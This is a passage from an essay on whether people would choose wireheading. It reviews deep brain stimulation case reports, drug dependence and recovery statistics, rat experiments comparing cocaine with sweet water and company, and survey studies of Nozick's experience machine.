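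The first was a 33-year-old German man who also suffered from severe anxiety. His electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried out settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him each time how he felt, on a scale from 1 to 10. Nautilus gives his answers:

| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
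| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts, the man smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. He and Synofzik nevertheless agreed on 3 volts, where his mood and anxiety were roughly normal and the battery would last longer. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting because he felt he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might not be healthy, and the man gave in. After a while he stopped coming to his check-ups.

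His request suggests that he did not simply want the most pleasant state available. He had felt a 10 only the day before, yet he settled for less and then asked for a little more, rather than asking for 4 volts at the start and holding out for it. He may, however, have asked for only as much as he thought a doctor would grant.

Synofzik and two colleagues used the case to ask who should decide a patient's level of happiness. They argued that doctors need not raise the stimulation above a therapeutic level just because a patient wants it, but they saw nothing wrong in principle with using stimulation to make people happier. Their main objections were the cost, the risks and the lack of evidence that it would do people good.

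The second patient was a young woman treated by the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys. *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* (Schermer, 2011) takes the story from an interview Denys gave to a Dutch newspaper. At one setting of the device, the woman suddenly felt very happy, although her compulsions were no better. She asked Denys to leave the settings alone because she finally felt well. He told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off.

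Schermer thinks the woman was probably not better off, though she does not rule it out. She argues that feeling good is not the same as well-being, and she questions how far we should trust a request that someone makes under stimulation.

The argument from current values is consistent with this request. Nothing in Denys's account suggests that the woman's happiness harmed her family, her work or anything else she cared about. At most, she might have given up a different setting that relieved her compulsions. She was in much the same position as Ruth when offered a harmless hour on the wire each evening, which Ruth should accept, judging by her current values.

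### Whether the patients felt pleasure

If the electrodes only gave the patients an urge to keep pressing, we learn little from their cases about the kind of wireheading that is hard to refuse.

Shizgal points out that a rat's pressing a lever for stimulation does not show that the stimulation feels good, although people who watch it usually assume so. Animals tend to repeat what gives them pleasure, but they may also repeat things that don't, because the brain controls a great deal of action without awareness. In the taste experiments that Robinson and Berridge describe, stimulation did not make rats appear to like food more, and Shizgal adds that it may make them appear to like it less. Some researchers dispute what this means. Olds called the rewarding sites "pleasure centres" in 1956, but wrote in his last publication that the question of pleasure was still open.

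The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach reviewed the reports on human patients and concluded that most of the electrodes had caused wanting rather than liking. Berridge told the BBC that stimulation made B-19 feel very sexually aroused and compelled to masturbate. The narcoleptic man and Portenoy's patient both described sexual feelings that built up without release, which sounds more like craving than enjoyment. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that people can mistake a surge of wanting for pleasure because the surge makes everything around them seem more attractive.

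This reading fits the heaviest users well but the man in Tübingen less well, because at 4 volts he rated his happiness at 10, smiled and lost all his anxiety. Moan and Heath also wrote that B-19 reported pleasure and euphoria, though they had a stake in that result. *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, a summary of the research on a discussion forum, finds that most of the transcripts point to wanting, and sometimes to an unpleasant nervousness, but accepts that an electrode did produce liking in a few cases.

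An electrode can probably make someone happy, at least for a while. But it is not clear that the people who compulsively pressed a button to stimulate themselves were happy. Patients who clearly were happy had no button, so nobody knows how often the man in Tübingen, for example, would have pressed one.

### Stimulation as a treatment for depression

More evidence comes from deep brain stimulation for depression that has resisted every other treatment. The neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano published the first study, of six patients, in 2005. They stimulated area 25, a small part of the cortex that seems to be overactive in depression. Mayberg told Nautilus that when they first switched on the current, one patient felt a sudden calm, which she compared to seeing the first green shoots after winter. The calm vanished as soon as they turned the current off. The lasting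 benefit came gradually, over months, and did not involve euphoria. Another patient, who had once had a drinking problem, went home and waited to feel intoxicated, but never did.

Other doctors stimulate the medial forebrain bundle, the tract that Rossi and Stutz's rats gave up food and water to stimulate. Mayberg thinks this is naïve and predicts that patients will demand more and more current. Thomas Schlaepfer, a psychiatrist in Bonn who uses the treatment, replied that his team had never seen hypomania, a state of unusual elation and energy, in their patients. He said that, at worst, too much current made them tingle as if they had drunk too much coffee.

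There is little sign that patients' stimulation settings keep rising. *Rewiring reward in addiction*, a review of brain stimulation in people with drug and alcohol problems, lists the settings doctors used in the nucleus accumbens. In one study, doctors raised the stimulation from 0.8 to 2.5 volts between the second and fifth weeks. In several others, the settings stayed mostly stable, apart from adjustments when a patient became hypomanic.

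Stimulating some sites does cause elation, which doctors treat as a side effect. *Opportunities and challenges for the use of deep brain stimulation*, a review of its use in depression, notes that doctors who stimulate the ventral striatum and the fibres next to it usually treat hypomania by lowering the voltage. In *Deep brain stimulation for treatment resistant obsessive compulsive disorder*, a study of ten patients, two became euphoric and talked excessively while doctors were adjusting their settings. The doctors reduced or stopped the stimulation within hours, and the symptoms disappeared immediately.

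But a stable voltage may reflect the doctor's wishes rather than the patient's. The man in Tübingen had asked for more than the 3 volts he went home on, but his settings alone would not show this. To find out whether patients seek ever higher settings, researchers would have to record what patients ask for or let them adjust the current within safe limits.

It is still surprising that stimulating the bundle makes some rats go hungry but makes patients jittery. One possible reason is that the targets may differ slightly, since researchers disagree about which human fibres correspond to the rat's. Another is timing. The rats received a burst of half a second or less each time they pressed the lever, so they could learn to link pressing with the reward. Therapeutic stimulation usually runs continuously, whatever the patient does, so no particular action comes just before a reward. If that is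 right, stimulation would be much more habit-forming when patients can trigger it themselves. Portenoy's patient, who could turn a dial and feel the result, fits this pattern.

It also isn't certain how well the treatment works. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) reports that a substantial share of patients improved quickly and stayed better when doctors stimulated the bundle. In some cases, depression returned soon after the current stopped and lifted again when it resumed. But longer trials comparing real with sham stimulation had not shown a clear difference.

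If the treatment does work, it may restore motivation more than pleasure. Pallikaras and Shizgal point out that depressed people rate the taste of sugar about as highly as other people do, but put less effort into getting rewards and expect less from them. They also doubt that dopamine explains the benefit, because stimulants that boost dopamine do not reliably relieve depression. If the benefit is mainly to motivation, a patient who asks to keep the current on may be asking to keep her interest in her family and work, which is the opposite of what Ruth fears from the wire.

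### From patients to healthy people

These patients or their doctors were using electrodes to treat pain, depression, narcolepsy or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and no patient chose one for pleasure. The pleasant effects were unexpected or part of someone else's experiment. We can therefore learn almost nothing from their cases about whether a healthy person would accept an electrode before trying it.

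We learn more from them about what people want afterwards, but illness complicates this too. At 1 volt, the man in Tübingen rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. Someone who feels this way and asks for more current may mainly want relief, and a healthy person might not feel the same need.

It also matters when a patient is asked whether she wants stimulation to continue. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) compares stimulation with drugs. A drug wears off, so the patient decides whether to take the next dose when the effect of the last one is weak or gone. Stimulation continues until someone turns it off, so a patient usually decides whether to keep it while it is acting on her. If it has changed what she cares about, she will judge it by the changed values. Pugh and colleagues warn that her wishes during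 stimulation may conflict with her long-term wishes without it.

Unlike most changes of values, this one may be easy to reverse. A doctor can switch the current off, wait, and ask the patient again. Patients could also say before surgery what they would want done if they later begged for a higher setting. Denys's patient made her request while the current was making her happy, and Schermer's account does not include what she thought of the request after the device was turned off.

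Striking cases are also more likely to be published. By about 2011, according to Schermer, more than 35,000 people had received electrodes for Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, and only a handful of reports describe anything like the woman with the ulcerated finger. This doesn't show that compulsive use is rare among people who could wirehead, because most of those patients had electrodes placed to control movement, and few had a dial that could make them feel so good.

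## Drug use as a test: who tries, who continues and who stops

Hardly anyone has had a device that stimulates their reward system, but many people have had the chance to take a drug. Some never try one, some try it and lose interest, and some keep using it until they can't easily stop.

### How far a drug resembles a wire

Cocaine acts directly on the brain by blocking the pumps that clear dopamine away, so released dopamine stays active for longer. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007) reports that the chemical effect of injected cocaine peaks within 4 to 20 seconds, which is close to reward on demand.

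Drugs differ from a wire in several ways:

- *Dose.* A drug spreads through the whole brain and then wears off, and too much of it can kill. An electrode acts on one small site for as long as the current flows.
- *Tolerance.* Many drugs lose some of their effect with repeated use, whereas current at some sites kept Olds's rats pressing as hard as ever.
- *Withdrawal.* People who stop taking heroin are ill for days, so they may carry on mainly to avoid the illness.
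- *Illness and law.* Drugs can ruin a person's health or lead to prison, and a safe, legal wire would do neither.

Because of the last difference, more people would probably try a safe wire than cocaine. Withdrawal makes it harder to tell why people continue, since they may be avoiding pain rather than seeking reward. Trying a drug is also a much smaller step than choosing life on a wire. Someone who drinks on Saturday nights gives up little else, as Ruth would if she accepted a harmless hour each evening.

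### Who tries

The US agency SAMHSA (2026) surveys more than 60,000 people a year about their drug use and mental health. In its 2025 tables, 87.2 per cent of adults had used nicotine or alcohol at some point, and 12.1 per cent had never used any drug, legal or illegal. Most people have therefore used a drug to change how they feel, but most have avoided the stronger drugs.

The first column below gives the share of adults who had ever used each drug by 2025. The other two columns show what share of people who had ever used the drug had used it recently, calculated from SAMHSA counts for 2024.

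| Drug | Adults who have ever used it | Of those, used in the past year | Of those, used in the past month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana | 50.3% | 46% | 32% |
| Hallucinogens | 18.9% | 20% | 5% |
| Cocaine | 15.4% | 10% | 4% |
| Methamphetamine | 5.7% | 15% | 9% |
| Heroin | 2.4% | 8% | 4% |

We would expect the low rates for cocaine and heroin if people judge by their current values, because these drugs can make people lose their work and their families. We would also expect them if people abstain because the drugs are dangerous, expensive and illegal. The two explanations make different predictions only when a drug becomes safer or easier to get.

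Marijuana offers a weak test of this. Between 2021 and 2025, several more US states opened legal shops, and the share of people who had used marijuana in the past year rose from 19.0 to 21.2 per cent. Among adults aged 18 to 25, the share fell. So easier access did not lead to a large increase in use, though marijuana was never hard to find and many people who wanted it already had it.

Asking abstainers for their reasons is unlikely to settle the matter, because the same answer can reflect different reasons. A woman who says she is afraid of cocaine may be thinking of an overdose or an arrest, and a safe, legal wire would remove both objections. Or she may be afraid of becoming someone who would neglect her children for it, which is the argument from current values. "I can't afford it" is also ambiguous, because it often means "I would rather spend the money on something else". And someone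 like Byrnes, who feels more or less indifferent when he imagines taking cocaine, could truthfully say he isn't interested without having weighed the drug against anything he cares about.

A more useful survey would ask abstainers whether they would take the drug if it were safe, free and legal, and then whether they would still take it if it made them care less about their families. Anyone who answered yes to the first question and no to the second would be refusing because of their values. The rates at which people try drugs don't show how many would answer this way.

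### How many users become dependent

Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994) used interviews with 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54 in *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants*. They counted someone as dependent if she had shown at least three of nine signs, either for a month or repeatedly over a longer time. The signs included failing to cut down and continuing despite knowing the drug was causing problems. About a third of smokers had become dependent at some point, compared with about 15 per cent each of drinkers and people who had used other drugs.

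These figures miss anyone who became dependent after the interview. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011), in *Probability and Predictors of Transition From First Use to Dependence*, allowed for this by estimating the chance that a user would become dependent within ten years of first use and over a lifetime. Their samples ranged from 2,259 cocaine users to 28,907 drinkers. Drug Policy Facts, a reference website, quotes the results:

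| Drug | Dependent within ten years | Dependent at some point in life |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% |

After ten years, almost the same share of cocaine users and smokers have become dependent. By then, most of the cocaine users who will ever become dependent have done so, compared with fewer than a quarter of the smokers who ever will. One possible reason is that smoking fits easily around a job and a family, so a smoker has little cause to stop while the habit is forming. Each cigarette changes her very little, like each of Gandhi's pills in Alexander's story. Cocaine causes trouble sooner, so users may either give it up or get into difficulty early.

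The simple learning model of Ruth's evenings predicted that after three uses she would prefer the wire to her friends. Most people who try cocaine don't develop such a preference. About four in five never become dependent, and only one in ten adults who had ever used it had used it in the past year. Real users can foresee the consequences of a habit, and they have to pay for the drug and get up for work the next day. Many may also have found the drug less rewarding than its reputation suggests.

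The figures probably make drugs look somewhat easier to leave than they are. SAMHSA doesn't survey people in prisons or other institutions, and nobody can interview users who have died. Some people who no longer use heroin have moved to fentanyl. People who chose to try a drug may also differ from those who didn't. Some abstainers may have stayed away because they had watched a parent become addicted, and they might have fared worse than the users did if they had tried it.

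Still, a few experiences of strong, direct reward usually don't displace everything else in a person's life. That counts against the idea that people avoid wireheading only because they haven't tried it.

### Rats that preferred sweet water to cocaine

Researchers can control a rat's alternatives far more closely than a person's. Lenoir and colleagues gave 43 rats a choice between two levers. One delivered a dose of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats first sampled each lever twice, so they knew what both did. They then chose between the levers eight times, ten minutes apart, and got only one reward each time.

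By the second day, the rats clearly preferred the sweet water. Over the whole study, 94 per cent of the animals did. They still took cocaine on about 16 per cent of choices, and they preferred cocaine to plain water.

Lenoir and colleagues then tried to reverse the preference:

- They raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions.
- They delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds, in case the rats chose it only because it came sooner.
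- They increased the number of presses needed for a reward from two to eight.
- They let 11 rats take cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, during which the rats' daily intake more than tripled.
- They gave ten rats an hour of free access to cocaine just before the choices began.

None of these changes made the rats prefer cocaine. Even among the 11 rats with the long history of heavy use, none preferred it. Ordinary sugar worked as well as saccharin, so saccharin's lack of calories didn't explain the result.

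A follow-up, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, measured how strongly rats preferred sweet water by increasing the work required to get it, up to 16 times the work required for cocaine, until they switched to cocaine. It also concluded that most rats value cocaine less than sweet water.

The review *Sugar addiction* is more cautious. It argues that rats seem less motivated to get sugar than cocaine or heroin, and that many of the studies in which they work hard for sugar used animals that had been short of food. Rats could work harder for cocaine and still choose sweet water when both are available, because working for the only reward on offer is a different test from choosing between two.

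By contrast, half of the rats that Rossi and Stutz tested gave up food and water for electrical stimulation. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but current in the right tract may displace natural rewards far more often than cocaine does. If so, people's fairly good record with cocaine is less reassuring about how they would respond to a well-placed electrode.

The rats learned what each lever gave them and pressed the one they preferred, so their choices aren't evidence that they judged their future by their present values. The experiments show that even heavy users don't automatically choose direct chemical reward, and that their choice depends on what else is available.

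### Company as an alternative

The company of other rats can be an even better alternative to drugs than sweet water. *What does a dollar mean to you?*, a paper on treating addiction, describes a 2021 study in which Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between cocaine and time with another rat. Every rat chose company every time, unless the experimenters made it wait a long time for its companion or punished it for the choice. Venniro's group first reported this kind of preference in 2018. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, and bonding also reduced how often they chose amphetamine.

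The review *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* finds that rewarding social contact can protect even rats that have taken drugs for a long time. Being isolated or being defeated by other animals generally makes rats take more amphetamine, cocaine, alcohol or heroin later.

*Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* tested rats that had learned to poke their noses into a hole for cocaine or heroin and had then gone without the drug. Time with young rats reduced their drug seeking. Rats would also work for artificial stimulation of the neurons that social contact activates. So rats will accept direct stimulation in place of social contact, at least when they are not offered a choice between the two.

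But company can also encourage drug use. *Social Contact Reinforces Cocaine Self-Administration in Young Adult Male Rats* found that rats took more cocaine when it came with a companion. The review *Is It Possible to Shift from Down to Top Rank?* reports that a rat takes more if its partner has cocaine too, and less if its partner has none. Caring about one's friends would therefore protect a person from a drug only if the friends weren't taking it. If everyone Ruth knew spent their evenings on the wire, her wish for company might lead her to use it too.

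### Soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam

In the early 1970s, the US government feared that thousands of soldiers would come home from Vietnam addicted to heroin, so it began testing their urine before they left. Those who tested positive had to go through detoxification, which delayed their return by two weeks, but they faced no other punishment. The sociologist Lee Robins followed a sample of soldiers after they got home.

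*Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (2016) reports that 34 per cent of the soldiers had used heroin in Vietnam and 20 per cent had shown symptoms of dependence there. In their first year at home, 10 per cent tried heroin again, but only 1 per cent became addicted again.

By these figures, well over half of the soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam showed symptoms of dependence, so for most of them it can't have been a weak drug or a brief experiment. Yet at most one in twenty of the dependent soldiers became addicted again that year, and around nine in ten of the soldiers who tried heroin at home did not.

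One reading is that the soldiers' old values had survived, and they stopped using heroin because it would have damaged their families, jobs and plans at home. But their circumstances had also changed. The article lists price, availability, social norms and the supply of other substances among the factors that mattered. A soldier might have used heroin in Vietnam because it was cheap and the war was frightening or dull, and stopped at home because heroin was no longer cheap and he was no longer at war.

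Learning theory suggests another reason the veterans were able to stop. Habits are tied to the situations in which people form them, and almost nothing at home resembled the places where these men had used heroin. Someone who becomes dependent in her own neighbourhood still passes the same streets and dealers every day after she quits. The veterans are good evidence that dependence need not be permanent, but they had unusually favourable conditions for stopping. A person with a wire in her head would not have the advantage of leaving it behind when she moved.

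### Wanting a drug and wanting not to want it

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described three addicts who take the same drug but differ in how they feel about wanting it. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain. He would rather act on the wish to abstain, but he takes the drug anyway. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

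The unwilling addict keeps his old values, but they no longer control what he does. Portenoy's patient was like this when she begged her family to limit her use of the stimulator. After ten contented years on the wire, Ruth would be a willing addict. An observer who saw only how often each of them used could not tell them apart.

SAMHSA asked people who felt they needed treatment for alcohol or drug use, but hadn't received it, why they had gone without, and let them give several reasons. Of these people, 82.5 per cent thought they should have been able to handle it on their own, and 68.4 per cent said they weren't ready to stop or cut back. People who feel they need treatment for something they aren't ready to give up probably both want the drug and wish things were different. Many of them seem at least partly like Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

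According to Robinson and Berridge's theory of incentive sensitisation, repeated doses can make some users' brain system for wanting over-react to the drug and to things associated with it, such as a pipe or a particular street. These users don't come to like the drug correspondingly more, and may like it less. The change can last for years after the last dose, so a former user may feel a strong urge to take a drug he no longer expects to enjoy, even long after withdrawal has ended.

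The ordinary update rule doesn't capture this. Suppose a man has learned to value a dose at 4 and an evening with his family at 6, so he stays at home. If sensitisation doubles the pull of the drug whenever he sees a reminder of it, that pull rises to 8 and he goes out, even though he still values the dose at 4 and the evening at 6. Craving also rises and falls, as it did in the heroin patients who offered more for a later dose when they were deprived.

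Lenoir and colleagues found a common sign of sensitisation in their rats, which ran about more after the same dose of cocaine on day 5 than on day 1. These rats still preferred sweet water to cocaine. Running about is only an indirect sign of wanting, but the result suggests that a sensitised animal can still choose a good alternative if it is available immediately.

Clinics use the same idea in contingency management, a treatment that gives patients money or vouchers for testing negative for drugs. The usual benefits of quitting, such as better health and a repaired marriage, are large but slow to arrive, whereas a voucher comes the same day. If a modest payment can keep someone from using, his urge can be resisted. But he may be choosing one quick reward over another rather than acting on his deeper values. *What does a dollar mean to you?* proposes adding rewards that the patient finds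 meaningful in themselves, though it describes the proposal as hypothetical.

### Whether people's values survive the drug

In SAMHSA's 2025 survey, 30.6 million US adults, or 11.6 per cent, reported having had a problem with drugs or alcohol at some time. Of these, 73.0 per cent considered themselves recovered or in recovery. Many people evidently come out of a period of harmful use caring about a life without the drug.

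However, the answers come only from people who believe they had a problem, and many users don't believe they have had one. SAMHSA estimates that 44.6 million people aged 12 or older met the criteria for a substance use disorder in the past year. At most about 5 million of them were under 18, because only that many adolescents had used alcohol or illicit drugs at all. That leaves at least 39 million adults with a disorder in a single year, about 9 million more than the number who think they have ever had a problem. The true gap must be wider, because many of the adults who think they have had a problem have recovered.

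Some of these adults may have a mild disorder that does them little harm. Others may be hiding the damage from themselves, and some may have stopped caring about what they have lost. Only the last group has had its values replaced, and a single survey can't distinguish that group from the other two. To identify it, researchers would have to ask people what they care about before they first use a drug and again several years later. They would also need a comparison group that never used the drug, because values change with age too.

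Recovery is also ambiguous, because a man who gives up drinking for his daughter's sake may have loved her throughout, or he may have become indifferent and learned to love her again after a frightening illness forced him to stop. Drugs cause many such problems, including debt, arrest and hangovers, which give even a thoroughly changed person a reason to quit. A safe and comfortable wire would cause none of them. People are therefore probably more likely to recover from drugs than they would be to give up a wire after living with it for years.

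## Surveys on machines and pills that promise a pleasant life

No safe and comfortable way to wirehead exists yet, so researchers describe something similar and ask people whether they would accept it. Most have used versions of the experience machine, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick devised to test whether people care about anything besides how their lives feel.

### Nozick's machine

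Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asks whether a person should plug into an experience machine for life. Neuropsychologists would float her in a tank and stimulate her brain through electrodes so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, coming out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. While in the tank, she would believe that everything was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need her to stay outside.

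Nozick thought that people would refuse, and he suggested three reasons. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years has no traits such as bravery or kindness. They also want contact with a reality deeper than one that people have built. He then imagined machines that would satisfy some of these wants, such as a "result machine" that would produce in the world whatever its user would have achieved. He found these disturbing too, because they would live people's lives for them.

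Nozick concluded that something matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. In 1989 he went further, arguing that a connection to reality is important whether or not anyone desires it. Surveys can show whether people refuse the machine and why, but not whether that claim is true. Nozick did not object to short visits, which he thought might be pleasant or even useful.

Philosophers have mostly used the machine to argue against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. In *Freebie Problem*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) give the simplest form of the argument: if hedonism were true, nearly all reasonable people would plug in, but they wouldn't, so hedonism is false. But someone might refuse only because her children need her, while believing that she would be better off plugged in. To exclude such cases,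 researchers often tell people to ignore their families and say what would be best for themselves. This instruction suits their purpose, but it removes what may be the main reason people like Ruth would refuse a wire.

The machine provides more than good feelings, unlike a wire. Ruth would seem to be raising happy children and doing good work in it. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, objects that such a life may include chances to pursue truth, beauty or philosophy. A mathematician in the tank could still produce a valid proof. So a person could accept the machine without caring much about pleasure. Someone who hates being deceived might refuse the machine but accept a wire, which requires no false beliefs.

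### Who refuses, and what happens when the question changes

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020, 77 per cent of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter the machine and 13 per cent said they would.

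Weijers also asked the students for their reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34 per cent of those who refused gave a reason that ignored the rules of the scenario, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Another 9 per cent said coming out every two years would be depressing. Some said they had responsibilities to other people.

Weijers then gave other students scenarios that removed possible distortions one at a time. In the last scenario, someone has been moving a stranger called Boris back and forth between reality and a machine without his noticing. Boris has spent half his life in each, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose reality or the machine for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked respondents to ignore Boris's family and friends, assume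 that the machine works perfectly, and say what would be best for Boris himself.

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, gives the size of each step, from which we can work out roughly how many chose the machine:

| Version | Chose the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 16% |
| For oneself, with fewer practical worries | about 32% |
| For a stranger | about 44% |
| For a stranger who has lived half his life in the machine | 55% |

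Practical worries therefore explain some refusals, though about two thirds of people still refused once Weijers had dealt with those worries. He attributes much of the remaining shift to a preference for the status quo. That preference should weaken when people choose for somebody else, and disappear when that person is equally used to both options. The effect of being used to both seems fairly reliable. In an earlier version of the comparison, with 217 students, 60 per cent chose the machine for a stranger who had lived in both worlds and 48 per cent for one who hadn't.

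But these steps also change whose values are involved. The students knew that Boris had enjoyed himself more in the machine, but almost nothing about what he loved. If they had made a table of weights for him, as we did for Ruth, they could have filled in only the column for feeling good. Ruth could refuse the machine because of her children and, without contradicting herself, recommend it to a stranger who has no children as far as she knows.

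This matters for an experiment by Löhr (2018), who tested whether philosophers answer more consistently than other people. They were only slightly more consistent across different versions of the machine. Löhr also judged that 46 per cent of the philosophers who preferred reality, and 39 per cent of the laypeople, had failed to imagine the scenario properly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers' answers included "I cannot ignore my husband and son". This is the kind of reason for refusing that the argument from current values predicts, although it is irrelevant to what is good for the person herself.

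### What happens when the family goes too

In his later experiments, Weijers directly tested how relationships affect the choice. He asked 140 Americans, recruited online, to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine in 2062. Life inside would be far more enjoyable, free of illness, and full of "enhanced versions" of their favourite people, though none of those people would be real. Forty-two per cent said that they should accept. He then asked another 101 people to imagine that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, so they would never see them again whether or not they accepted. Of this group, 68 per cent accepted.

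Both groups were told to ignore the effects on their families, so the 26-point rise probably comes from what the respondents themselves would lose. By her current values, Ruth has much less reason to stay outside if her children have gone for good. But a preference for the status quo predicts the same rise, because the life she was used to ended when everyone left and she can no longer keep it by refusing.

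Weijers also found that, in the first version, people were more likely to plug in if they were interested in virtual reality or had felt more depressed in the past week, and less likely if they described their lives as flourishing. We would expect the results for depression and flourishing if people compare the machine with the life they have, since a depressed person has less to give up. But when Weijers controlled for people's other answers, those with more supportive relationships were more likely to plug in, in both versions, perhaps because they looked forward to the enhanced friends. Weijers tested many variables without correcting for the number of tests and calls the search "fishing", so some of these patterns may be due to chance.

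### Real money and an undetectable fake

People lose nothing by turning down an imaginary machine, but Gonzalo Arrieta Zefferino ran an experiment on a related question in which the choices affected someone's pay. According to the AEA RCT Registry (2023), participants chose on behalf of another participant, "Alex", who would receive two economics books. The books contained handwritten notes to Alex that were either from the authors or fake. Alex preferred the genuine notes but would never be able to tell the difference. Participants said how much of a surprise cash bonus, up to $50, they would take away from Alex to make sure he got the genuine notes.

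Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* reports that 42 per cent of participants judged Alex's welfare by what was true, regardless of what he believed, 22 per cent judged it only by what he believed, and 29 per cent by both. So about seven in ten gave some weight to a fact that Alex would never experience. Doubts about technology can't explain this, because the experiment involved no machine, and neither can attachment to a familiar life, because Alex didn't own either set of books.

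The result supports the premise that people care about things other than feelings. It doesn't test whether people would hold on to those values if they knew the values would change, because Alex prefers genuine notes throughout. The stakes were also low, and some participants may simply have disliked helping to fool him.

### Pills and pure pleasure

Hindriks and Douven (2018) came closer to wireheading by comparing a short version of Nozick's machine with an experience pill. Twenty-nine per cent of participants accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pill changes a person's feelings, much as amphetamines or cocaine might, but not her perception of the world. Someone who takes it still lives with her real family, but she gives up having feelings that suit her situation and may, for example, feel cheerful at a funeral.

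In the other study, Inglis described a machine that gives its users only a constant high like that of heroin, with no simulated world, and asked people to imagine that every sentient being was connected to one. Only 5.3 per cent said this was a good future that we should want to bring about. The study was the first on the subject at a Chinese university, but nobody asked people elsewhere the same question, so we can't tell how much culture influenced the answers.

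The gap between 53 and 5.3 per cent is roughly what we would expect if people judge by their current values. A pill that leaves family and work in place is like the harmless hour on the wire that Ruth should accept. Inglis's machine would wipe out everything people care about except pleasure, so they should reject it even though no one would be left behind to suffer.

The gap could also have other explanations. A pill is more familiar than a world of machines, and taking one is a much smaller change. Inglis also asked about everybody's future rather than the respondent's own, and someone might be happy to plug herself in but still think it wrong to plug in the whole world. A better test would offer a single person a permanent electrode that produced only pleasure, and vary how much of her life it displaced.

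### People who learn that they are already in the machine

Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed Nozick's question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine. In the version quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022), the staff apologise for a mistake: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." The student can return to real life, or stay connected and forget the conversation.

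De Brigard varied what the students heard about life outside. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives three of the results below, and the figure for the unfamiliar life follows from one that Weijers reports:

| Life outside the machine | Wanted to leave |
|---|---|
| A maximum-security prison | 13% |
| No description | 54% |
| Not at all like the life so far | 41% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

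The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13 per cent as the result of the whole reversed experiment, but that figure is only for the prison version. Nozick had ruled out such comparisons in 1989, since almost anyone might prefer a machine to a life of misery. The Monaco result is more surprising, because half the students wanted to stay in the machine even though leaving it would have given them both truth and luxury.

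De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they have been living, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) also mentions aversion to risk, which would make people wary of any life they know little about. The survey groups had only 24 students each, so a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. But Basil Smith (2011) found something similar in a more varied group from two countries, where 71 per cent wanted to stay, compared with 59 per cent of De Brigard's students in the closest version.

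### Habit or attachment

People who refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it may be biased towards whatever they already have, but they may also be acting on values that their lives have formed. Suppose Ruth learns that she has always lived in a machine and that her children exist only there. She doesn't want to leave them, so by her current values she stays. Someone with no attachments at all might also stay, just because they are reluctant to change. We can't tell these two people apart by their answers to the reversed scenario, because it moves everything a person loves into the machine along with the status quo.

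*Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes a philosopher who learns at a weekend conference that she lives in a machine, and takes a pill that brings her out into reality. Most of her family and friends either don't exist there or are in machines themselves. Her father does exist, but he isn't the man she knows as Dad. Weijers finds that far more people choose the machine in this story than in Nozick's, and he attributes the difference to a bias towards the status quo. But if the philosopher went back to be with Dad, she would have a good reason that has nothing to do with habit.

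Dad was never real, so whether she has a reason to return depends on what she values. She may have loved him on the understanding that he was a conscious person, or she may love that particular character whatever he turns out to be, and most people have never had to decide between the two.

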